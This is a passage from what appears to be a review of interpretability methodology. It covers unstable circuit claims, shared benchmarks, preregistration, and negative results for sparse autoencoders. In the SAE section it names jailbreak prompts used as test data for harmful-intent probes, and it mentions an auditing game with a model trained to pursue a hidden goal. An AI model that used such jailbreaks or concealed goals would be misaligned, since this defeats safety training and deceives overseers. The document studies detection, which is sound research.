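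Standardising the metric would reduce the flip rate the most, but only to 59.4 percent. Standardising any other single choice would leave it above 70 percent. Circuit size depends mostly on other choices. The kind of ablation combined with the kind of corrupted prompt explained 79 percent of the variation in log size, and the metric explained less than 1 percent, so comparing sizes alone would not show that the metric has the largest effect on the flip rate.

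#### How much of this is circuit size

Nobody has tested whether these results hold for a larger model or another task. Mahale also chose the program that writes the claims, and this choice can affect the flip rate. Moving the boundaries between size classes changed the rate only slightly, to between 70 and 77 percent, but dropping size from the claims lowered it to 57 percent.

Differences in size can also make related circuits look unrelated. Of the model's 32,491 edges, the threshold rule selected 10 in 2,492 cases and 10,000 in 2,067, so about four-fifths of all pairs compare circuits of different sizes. If a 10-edge circuit lay entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their overlap would be only 0.1 percent. Even then, the small circuit could be in the late layers while most of the large one was in the early layers. In some cases, the two most common claims, which Mahale regards as contradictory,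 may therefore describe a small circuit and a larger one that contains it.

When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5 percent, versus 42.3 percent for random circuits. On average, then, the discovered circuits give more consistent claims than random ones. But circuits with 5,000 or more edges lower the average flip rate because they all lead to the same claim. Among same-sized pairs of smaller circuits, the flip rate works out to about 45 percent. From 500 to 2,000 edges, random circuits are more consistent than discovered ones, because that many random edges touch nearly every component and almost always produce the same claim.

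#### The filing criterion

Mahale proposes that a company should be able to file a claim only if the most common claim accounts for at least 1 − α of the specifications, where α is the tolerated share of disagreement. The company would have to list the defensible choices, publish the program that writes the claims, and report how many specifications produced no circuit. With a generous tolerance of 20 percent, the threshold is 80 percent, and the IOI claim fails with 41.1 percent. Even the vaguest version, which has only two possible claims, fails with 73 percent.

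This rule is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. But it measures agreement, and analyses can agree for uninteresting reasons. A company that considered only circuits of 5,000 edges or more would get a perfect score, even though analyses of random circuits of that size agree just as completely. The rule also needs a random baseline and some check on who decides which choices are defensible. In Mahale's own grid, 52 percent of the surviving specifications used one metric, because that metric almost never failed the threshold rule while the other three failed it most of the time.

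### Ties and other details of the comparison

The method used to compare two circuits can also affect how similar they look. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a proof-checking language. They generated the proofs from fixed rules, so they knew which steps combined simpler ones.

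Sheng and Fu asked whether an ordinary model and a model with 75 percent of its weights fixed at zero used the same attention heads. For each model, they listed the ten heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. On proofs that both models got right, the average overlap between the lists was 0.666, roughly equivalent to eight of the ten heads matching. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking the heads in numerical order, which favoured the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

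Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, barely above the random baseline of 0.155. High overlap can also be uninformative if the random baseline is high. Two extractions from the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline at 75 percent sparsity was 0.75 to 0.77.

Other findings were more robust. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit, from a compact core to a wider graph that included supporting components. For each kind, the ranking of three training conditions by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. They also ablated the components that appeared in a combined task's circuit but not in the circuits for its simpler parts. In the sparse model, accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent, while accuracy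 on the simpler tasks stayed above 99 percent. So a claim about what a group of components does may hold up even when the list of top heads changes.

### Different edges, same behaviour

If two circuits with few edges in common do the same job, their differences may not matter much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for this. The researchers gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, sequences of unrelated words in which a five-word phrase occurs twice. The model has to repeat the word that followed the phrase the first time. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each model, 75 in all, using ACDC, which removes edges one by one if patching them has little effect.

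Average overlap between circuits from different bands ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 more, so the low overlap between bands does not show that the models handle rare and common words differently. A circuit extracted from one sample also worked about as well on another sample from the same band, with accuracy between 99.0 and 101.7 percent of the original. In the largest model this was true even though only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band.

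The edges found in only one band were also generic. Adding them to the common core, the edges shared by all conditions, improved accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as on the band where they were found. Only 1 or 2 percent of these single-band edges appeared in all three extractions. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 percent of the gap between the common core and the full circuit.

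To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations had already confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. For word frequency, the tests could reliably detect an advantage of about 1 to 3 percentage points on a circuit's own frequency band. The tests could not show whether the models use different features inside the same component.

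The circuits were not fully interchangeable between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 percent accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 72 percent accurate on rarer words. The researchers' explanation is that the rare-word circuits are larger and include most of the edges in the others.

Granularity made an even bigger difference. In the largest model, the edges common to all conditions were nearly useless on their own. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same components, as most earlier studies had done, raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. A researcher who scored the circuit that way would think the few common edges explained nearly all of the model's behavior on the task.

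#### Why Mahale found the opposite

Mahale replies that the IOI circuits were not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of prompts, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

Mahale's evidence is weaker than it looks, because the smallest circuits were right on only 51 percent of prompts. If "right" means choosing the correct name over the wrong one, as is usual for IOI, that is about chance. Circuits that don't work cannot show whether working circuits share a mechanism. The largest circuits were right 95 percent of the time, and kappa was still near zero, but this shows only that their few mistakes fell on different prompts. By contrast, nearly every circuit in Bayat Makou and colleagues' study kept at least 80 percent of its model's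 accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the main method fixed, while Mahale changed the method. The choice of method can determine whether researchers find a working circuit at all. On Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, the circuits found by EAP-IG were 2 percent accurate, compared with 88 percent for ACDC circuits of the same size. Some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore be due to EAP-IG, although any method that averages noisy scores and applies a cutoff will be unstable to some degree.

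#### Algorithms that outlast their heads

An explanation may also be stable at one level of description and unstable at another. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). The models' performance barely changed when individual heads changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which turns "11" into "12" or "Thursday" into "Friday", lost its role late in training as another head took over.

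The steps of the IOI algorithm persisted through these changes. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads responsible for a step and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could have contributed to that step. The ratios were generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles. Results were similar in models up to 2.8 billion parameters, with some differences. For instance, the 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads, and the heads that lower the score of a repeated name helped Pythia but hurt GPT-2 small.

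This is good evidence that a description in terms of roles can remain accurate when the heads filling those roles change. It doesn't show how analysis choices affect the circuit, because the model changed while the analysis stayed the same. The researchers also looked for heads that fitted roles they already knew, so they could have missed a new mechanism working alongside the old one. They studied only one family of models, on tasks simple enough for small models, and they think such tasks may allow fewer algorithms than harder ones would.

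### What a shared benchmark can fix

One remedy is for everyone to use the same settings. The MIB benchmark has four tasks and fixes the corrupted version of every prompt. It scores methods on private test data, which for IOI includes names and objects that do not occur in the public data.

Mueller and colleagues also remove the choice of a single threshold. They measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model's edges, using

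f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. They then summarise the results in two ways, because researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, so it rewards circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the average gap between f and 1, rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes. If a method leaves out the negative name mover heads and f rises to 1.2, its CPR improves and its CMD gets worse.

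Common rules let researchers see which methods help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, found that combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. This fits Méloux and colleagues' diagnosis that noisy scores are a large part of the problem.

But standardising the settings does not show that they are right. Two laboratories that use the same prompts, metric and ablation should get more similar circuits, but both circuits could still depend on those settings. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the corrupted prompts and the metric partly define the task. If the corrupted IOI prompt replaces a name with a random one, the circuit explains how the model prefers the indirect object to a random name, which is only part of how it produces the indirect object. MIB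 also ranks methods, and a method with a good average score can still return an unstable circuit for a particular model and task. To make a claim about that model, researchers still have to vary the settings themselves and report which parts of the circuit remain.

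## Preregistering interpretability experiments

A researcher with thousands of defensible analyses available can try several and report the one that worked, without feeling dishonest. If a claim is false but each analysis has a 5 percent chance of supporting it, the chance that at least one of 20 independent analyses supports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Analyses of the same prompts overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but readers who see only the successful analysis can't calculate it.

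Preregistration means recording the predictions, the analysis and the decision rules before seeing the results they concern. This makes it harder to try analyses until one gives the desired result, which psychologists call p-hacking. It also exposes HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"), in which researchers present an idea that the results suggested as if they had predicted it. If the predictions are public, readers can also see when a paper leaves one out.

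Preregistration doesn't make a bad test good. Patching along a single direction can still affect the output through a dormant pathway, even if the experiment was registered. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* gives an example from social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be nearly 100 percent accurate, because very few posts do, while predicting the actual number is much harder. Preregistration would not make the easy question a better test, but it would show whether the researchers had started with the hard one.

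Medical researchers were already registering clinical trials when psychologists took up preregistration after their field's replication crisis. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempt to repeat published psychology studies. As Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 97 percent of the original studies had statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did, and the effects were about half as large. Preregistered studies in the social sciences have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if preregistration reduces false positives, but the researchers who chose to preregister may already have been more careful.

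### Registered reports and the NeurIPS workshops

A preregistration is a dated plan that nobody has to review. In a registered report, reviewers judge the question and the method before the experiments, and the journal accepts the paper on that basis whatever the result. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that debates about preregistration often leave it unclear whether anyone reviews the plan. This difference matters most for negative results. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, note that preregistering a study does not make journals more likely to publish a null result, although other researchers can at least find the registration.

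Machine learning's "pre-registration" workshops used registered reports. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, in *The pre-registration workshop*, trace them to a small computer vision trial in 2019 and a pilot at NeurIPS in 2020. They wanted researchers to publish reasonable ideas that had failed, so that other groups would not waste time on them. For the 2021 workshop, authors submitted proposals of up to five pages with no confirmatory results. If a proposal was accepted, its authors ran the experiments and could submit a full paper the following spring. According to the organisers' guide, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, reviewers of the full papers checked only that the authors had made a good-faith attempt to carry out the plan.

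The pilot led to 23 full papers, which Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020) collected in *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. The 2021 workshop accepted ten proposals, including one on methods that score the importance of input features. The organisers called the pilot a success and mentioned requests to repeat it, so some researchers liked the format. Testing whether the format makes results more reliable would require comparing these papers with similar ones that went through ordinary review.

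### How common it is, and who can check the dates

Preregistration remains rare. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) wrote that NLP researchers seldom discussed it, and they argued for registered reports. AI research venues still did not require preregistration in 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability studies are preregistered. At least nine papers from 2026 on interpreting models report preregistered predictions, which is very few for such an active field.

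Some of the nine report clear failures. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of SAE features in Gemma, the decision rule gave the opposite of the predicted result. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) sorts its predictions into passed, failed and unscoreable, and never counts an unscoreable prediction as a pass.

The date of a preregistered plan is often harder to check than its predictions. With a public registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, a third party records when the plan arrived. Many AI researchers instead save the plan in Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. Git takes the date from the author's own computer, and the author can change it. *The Quine Test* (2026) and *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) both state that their timestamps are local in this way.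 *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) is too generous in calling a Git timestamp an "immutable mark". A Git date is good evidence only if someone else, such as the site that hosts the repository, recorded when the file arrived.

Many researchers also publish a hash, a short string computed from the file that contains the plan. Changing the file changes the hash, so readers can check that a copy matches the original. But a hash shows when the plan existed only if the author published the hash at the time. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges that only a private repository records the date of its plan, 26 October 2026.

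### Four attempts

In 2023, Alex Turner's team studied a 15-layer network that moves a mouse through a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so it was unclear whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner when the two were far apart. Team members recorded their own predictions as they worked. After the first phase of experiments, but before releasing the results, they published a questionnaire to collect readers' probabilities. One question was whether a linear probe halfway through the network could recover the cheese's position with more than 70 percent accuracy. The team also promised to publish the results even if unimpressive.

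This was closer to forecasting than to preregistration, because the team had already seen the first results and did not commit to an analysis. Public comments showed that readers made their predictions before the results came out, but only the team could vouch for when its own members made theirs. Some questions were about what the team would conclude, such as whether the network contained at least two competing sub-policies, so those forecasts depended on the experimenters' judgement as well as on the network.

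Mahale came much closer to the full procedure in the multiverse study of the IOI circuit. Mahale fixed the thresholds on 6 August 2026 and tagged the plan in a public repository before starting the main run. Mahale also drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes, so that neither could be presented as a surprise. An append-only log lists every departure from the plan and whether Mahale decided on it before or after seeing the result it affected. One of the three graded predictions failed. Anyone can compare the tagged plan with the paper, but the plan has no registry timestamp.

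When some of the confidence intervals turned out to be unusable, Mahale declined to construct a better estimator, because choosing a method in response to a result was the problem under study. This may have been too strict. Preregistration would have allowed Mahale to report corrected intervals labelled as post hoc.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical pass marks for an explanation of a small transformer that reads strings of brackets. The KL divergence between the explanation's outputs and the model's had to be below 0.0001, the error in the predicted weights had to be below 0.001, and the correlation between predicted and measured effects had to exceed 0.99 for both patching and ablation. The KL divergence was 1.74 times the limit, which would have been easy to accept as close enough if no limit had been fixed.

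The explanation passed the other three tests, but McCann acknowledges that it could hardly have failed them. McCann had built it from the model's own weights, so the weights matched by construction. The original plan was to predict the effects by attribution patching, a quick gradient-based estimate. These predictions were unreliable, and their correlation with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five training runs. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path and must match the measured effect apart from small numerical errors. The correlation rose above 0.9995, but it no longer tested the explanation.

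The thresholds were more informative when McCann applied the explanation of one training run to the others. The explanation failed all three tests, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. These failures led to the paper's main hypothesis, that separately trained networks compute the same function in rotated coordinates. McCann describes a change to the training penalty as the only deviation from the original plan, but also switched to integrated gradients and abandoned the planned Tracr specification. A log like Mahale's would have made these other deviations clear. McCann says the thresholds were set before the analysis but cites no registry entry, so only McCann can confirm the timing.

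In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied whether separately trained models come to represent the same inputs in similar ways. A table lists every preregistered prediction and its outcome, with the failures in bold. They predicted that correcting for chance similarity would greatly weaken the tendency of larger Pythia models to resemble vision models more closely. By one measure, the correlation between model size and similarity to vision models had to fall by at least 0.10, but it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. Three secondary tests depended on this prediction, so the team did not run them.

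They also list 12 deviations and seven errors in their own designs. One of their decision rules returned the verdict "genuine global loss" for a trend that had not been lost, and in the table they call this false as worded. Another check failed on differences of about 10⁻¹³, which are rounding errors, and the team accepted it after seeing the result. This seems sensible, and readers can judge for themselves because the team disclosed it.

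Shi and colleagues recorded when they froze each plan, but for one experiment they rely on file creation times to show the order of events, because an automated check looked in the wrong directory. The appendix gives the predictions, decision rules and deviations, so readers can compare them with the outcomes. For the timing, readers have to trust the team's own records.

### A sample plan

Wang and colleagues identified head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small (counting from zero) as a name mover. A researcher might preregister a new test of that claim as follows. The thresholds are illustrative.

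| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences, this head copies the indirect object's name to the output |
| Already seen | The published IOI results, and a pilot on 50 sentences that the test will not reuse |
| Sample | 400 sentences, each worded differently and written after registration, on which the model prefers the right name. If it gets more than 10 percent of the candidate sentences wrong, the test is invalid |
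| Intervention | Make a copy of each sentence with "Alice" in place of "Mary". Patch the head's output at the last token from the Alice run into the Mary run, holding every other head and MLP at its Mary-run value |
| Metric | The rise in the logit of "Alice" minus the logit of "Bob", a name that appears in neither sentence |
| Prediction and threshold | The average rise is above 0.5, and so is its whole 90 percent confidence interval |
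| Null model | The same patch applied to each of the other 143 heads, most of which should not copy names. This head must rank in the top seven |
| Negative control | Change the place instead of the name. The average must stay within 0.1 of zero |
| If the interval is entirely below 0.5 | Conclude that the head does not copy names this strongly in such sentences |
| If the interval includes 0.5 | Report the test as inconclusive |
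| If only the null model or the negative control fails | Conclude that the head affects the names, but that the test does not show a specific copying role |

Holding the other components fixed prevents the backup heads from compensating. The comparison with "Bob" rules out a head that only lowers the score of "Mary" or raises the scores of all names. The plan requires a rank in roughly the top 5 percent rather than first place, because the model has at least two other name movers.

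The threshold determines the sample size. If the true average is 0.75 and the standard deviation across sentences is 1.5, the standard error with 400 sentences is 0.075, and the test has about 95 percent power. A failed test would be evidence against this head having this role in these sentences, but it would not show that GPT-2 small has no name movers.

### Exploratory work and safe predictions

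Much interpretability research is exploratory. Nobody could have registered the IOI circuit before finding it, and Redwood's researchers improved their account of induction heads by using each score to decide what to change next. At a panel discussion that Besançon and colleagues describe, Miriah Meyer objected that preregistration could harm design research, which changes direction along the way. Tamarinde Haven, a panellist who spoke about qualitative research, called preregistration "a plan, not a prison". Researchers can depart from it as long as they say so.

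Researchers can preregister the few claims that are ready for a test and label everything else as exploratory. *Not One Belief* (2026) began with two registered hypotheses about how a model's confidence changes when a user tries to mislead it. The paper reports that both failed and labels all its other results exploratory, apart from two later preregistered studies. An even simpler method is to mark each post hoc analysis with a dagger, as Chen does in the scoring-shortcut study.

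Rigid plans may also encourage researchers to make predictions that can't fail. One of Shi and colleagues' rules required at least 70 percent of the links shared by two graphs to be between nearest neighbours. But as they point out, such links made up about 84 percent of the language models' graphs, so links shared at random would have passed. They also predicted that two quantities would cancel out but did not say how closely, so nobody could grade the result. Researchers can catch the first problem by calculating how often a null model would pass, and fix the second by specifying a numerical tolerance.

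Researchers can also state how confident they are in each prediction, as Turner's questionnaire asked readers to do. We learn little when a prediction made with 95 percent confidence comes true. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) lists fourteen predictions with the confidence assigned to each in advance. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results, so not all of them were safe predictions. In a registered report, reviewers can also reject a trivial hypothesis before anyone tests it.

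### When the authors could have looked first

In a psychology experiment, researchers register their plan before the participants have answered. An interpretability researcher may be studying a model that is already available, such as GPT-2 small, which has been public since 2019. The researcher could run the whole experiment in an afternoon, register the result as a prediction, and run it again. Readers couldn't detect this from the registration, even if the registry is public.

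The temptation is greater when each attempt takes almost no effort. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Vaccaro's preregistration template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand. This information is useful, but it depends on researchers answering honestly.

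It is safer to test the claim on prompts the researchers have not seen, ideally ones someone else keeps, like the private test data in the MIB benchmark. *Before the Choice* (2026) used a locked test set to check whether a probe could read information about the option a model did not choose. The probe stayed near chance on 293 pairs of examples. The study recorded the hypothesis as "not met" and retired the test set, so nobody could keep adjusting the probe until it passed. A follow-up then examined whether the information was missing or the probe had failed to read it.

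Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and run the test on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The rules have to be precise enough for an outsider to apply.

They tried this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, language models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, although the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, the models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, although neither day was lower on average. The team used 11 combinations of prompts and settings and counted a combination as a successful hack if it shifted the result by at least 3 percentage points in the desired direction. Across 20 models, 73.9 percent of hacks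 on the first task and 72.7 percent on the second failed on the next model. The team registered the experiment on AsPredicted in March 2026, and six of seven earlier hacks failed on the first eligible model released after that.

Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the hacks may have been luck. With 100 diary pairs, a model that guessed at random would count as hacked about 31 percent of the time. The protocol is also meant to rule out lucky results, but fresh diaries might have ruled out many of them without a new model.

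The idea needs some changes for interpretability. Researchers need access to the next model's activations, so the model must have open weights unless they work at the company that made it. They also can't register a prediction about head 9 of layer 9, because that head will probably do something else in a different model. But Tigges and colleagues found that roles can persist when individual heads change, so researchers could predict that the next eligible model will contain at least one name mover. They would search for the head with one set of sentences and test it on another. If they found none, the original claim about GPT-2 small could still be true, but they would have evidence against a more general claim about language models.

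## Publishing negative and partial results

A failed prediction helps other researchers only if someone publishes it. Suppose 100 teams independently test a method that improves accuracy by 1 percentage point, and each team's estimate has a standard error of 2 points. About seven teams will get an estimate above 3.9 points, the approximate threshold for statistical significance, and those estimates will average 4.8 points. If only those seven teams publish, readers will see seven accurately reported, similar estimates that average nearly five times the true effect. The average over all 100 teams would have been close to 1 point.

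Most of the studies missing from the literature would report null results, which show only that a test did not detect the effect it looked for. A negative result is stronger, because it is evidence that a hypothesis or method fails at a stated target. Leaving out null results biases the average published effect, even if each one is uninformative by itself. Reviewers do have some reason to find them dull, since a small sample or a bug can easily produce one.

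Selection also happens inside papers. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), Stephen Casper criticised interpretability researchers for relying on hand-picked examples and easy tasks. A researcher who inspects 1,000 neurons and prints the five clearest may describe those five correctly, but readers can't tell whether the method works on five neurons or on 900. Casper wanted researchers to compare their tools with competing ones and to try them on problems an engineer might have, such as finding a flaw deliberately planted in a network. One defence of case studies is that a single well-tested example can show that networks sometimes contain a certain mechanism, though it provides very little evidence of how often the method would find one.

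Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, knew of only two papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. In one, SAE latents were worse than neurons at separating geographic facts, and in the other, SAEs were worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model. Kantamneni and colleagues also found only a few successes, each a single detailed example, with baselines of varying quality. Some failures may have gone unpublished, or few people may have compared SAEs with other methods.

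### Testing SAEs on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. The team had put much of its effort into SAEs, and reasoned that if SAEs were to be useful for ambitious goals later, they should already help with something. It tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training) that stopped the model from refusing.

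The researchers expected SAEs to help on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every direction in the activations, including many that predict the label only in the training set. A probe restricted to a few SAE latents should have to rely on the main concepts. To test this, they trained probes on one set of sources and prompt changes and tested them on another.

| | Training and validation | Unfamiliar test set |
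|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), a benchmark of requests that look toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Two role-play prompts, a "cocky genius" persona and a nonsense suffix found by optimisation | An "evil confidant" persona and a prompt by a well-known jailbreaker |
| Changes that make a request harmless | Count the words in it, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or list synonyms for its key words |
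| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |

The activations came from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model. The baseline, a linear probe on the activations themselves, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data.

The best single SAE latent could not fit the training set. Probes that used several latents (the researchers mention both five and about 20) were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The published SAEs for this model were trained on ordinary web text, so the team also fine-tuned them on chats, which closed only about half the gap.

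The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, with no limit on the number of latents. On familiar data, these probes scored at most 0.0024 below the probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar data, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with fine-tuned ones. With the 0.048 drop, the probe ranks about 1 in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, instead of 1 in 1,000. The SAEs had apparently discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

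The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. While inspecting the latents that best separated the two training sources, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, because every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this and other accidental differences, which also kept the linear probe from learning them. The baseline was also at 0.999, so SAEs could have matched it but had almost no room to beat it.

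Smith and colleagues decided to do less basic SAE research and try other directions, including comparing pairs of models and studying models that reason at length. They described the probing results as disheartening but not enough to justify this change alone. Other teams had reported failures in steering and unlearning, and most successes were in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns used to search text). Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful sometimes, but thought the field had over-invested in them.

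### A wider test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a more general test, since any one task could easily be a bad match for SAEs. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence followed from another. They compared SAE probes, using 16 or 128 latents, with five methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

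For each dataset, they chose the baseline that did best on validation data and recorded its test score. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and chose again in the same way, so test scores never influenced which SAE they picked. If SAEs were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools, the second test score should have been higher on average. They could not use this procedure with noisy labels or shifted data because validation scores are unreliable there, so they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression instead.

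| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 examples, balanced | SAE probes chosen for 14 of 113 datasets, with a slight loss in performance |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent positive examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the labels altered at random | No meaningful average gain |
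| Shifted data | Eight datasets with changes such as another language or altered names | Logistic regression usually better |

The result depends on averaging across datasets. SAE probes performed best on some individual datasets, and the validation step selected them for up to 40 datasets in some conditions. But the researchers found no way to tell in advance when to use them.

Several early successes disappeared when the team improved the baselines. For example, SAE probes that read only the last token beat the best last-token baseline on 2.2 percent of datasets. Combining latents from every token raised this to 19.6 percent, but it fell to 8.7 percent when the baseline could combine tokens too. The team found a latent that identified ungrammatical sentences wrongly labelled as grammatical in a standard dataset, but logistic regression could also find them.

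The two studies are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, worked on both, and both mainly used the same published SAEs for the same layer of the same model family. Apollo Research, a different group, also found that linear probes did better when it tested probes for deception. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting misuse of biology when the probes used each latent's maximum activation over the prompt.

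### Was it a test of SAEs?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the comments on the DeepMind post that sparse probing does not test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely. He expected that a probe on a few SAE latents might generalise no better than an ordinary probe, even if the SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand. He thought the experiment tested the broader idea that a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few sensible concepts. He was glad to have the result, but thought it showed a limitation of interpretability in general, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect it to help.

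DeepMind replied that SAEs have to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Scores slightly below the linear probe's would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested that SAEs had not found the right concepts. The team also changed its plans because SAEs had failed at other tasks and had known defects, such as missing features. Its members disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. Marks accepted that such defects count against SAEs specifically, but he argued that people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole if a method that involves no interpretation beats an SAE. He counts linear probes as such a method when researchers use them only as classifiers.

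Marks is right about the sparse probes. Smith and colleagues nearly conceded this in the post, writing that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should win. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and an accidental pattern in the training data may have its own latent, just as a real concept does. But Marks's objection doesn't apply to the reconstruction experiment. The probes in that experiment could use everything the SAE preserved and still did worse on unfamiliar data, so at least part of the problem lay with the SAEs.

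Another commenter pointed out that the model might use a concept slightly different from the one in the benchmark's labels. An SAE could represent the model's version correctly and still perform worse than a probe trained on those labels. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse, because failing that test would be stronger evidence against them.

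Marks would also accept a test in which people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three of the shifted datasets, using a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two datasets, keeping only the top-ranked latent improved the AUROC, by 0.024 and 0.052, while the third seemed to need all eight. Marks and colleagues had earlier removed gender-related latents, without using gender labels, from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. He has since acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words also works well on that task.

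Together, the results are good evidence that SAEs of the 2024 designs give no consistent advantage in detecting a concept for which researchers already have labelled examples. They don't rule out that some SAEs do better at this, that better training could help, or that SAEs are useful when nobody knows what to look for. Researchers still need controls to interpret good scores on those other uses, as the experiments with partly random SAEs showed.

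### Where SAEs have helped

Most of the successes since then involve discovery. Google DeepMind cites work by Jiang and colleagues on how Grok-4 differed from other leading chat models. They ran the models' answers through an open model, compared the SAE latents that the answers activated, and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. This requires no access to Grok-4's internals, because the SAE is used only to sort text. Another method, HypotheSAEs, uses SAEs to suggest what in a set of texts might predict a label.

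SAEs also helped researchers in an auditing game, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked them to find it. But Marks later noted that searching the model's training data by meaning also worked well, which makes the SAE result less impressive.

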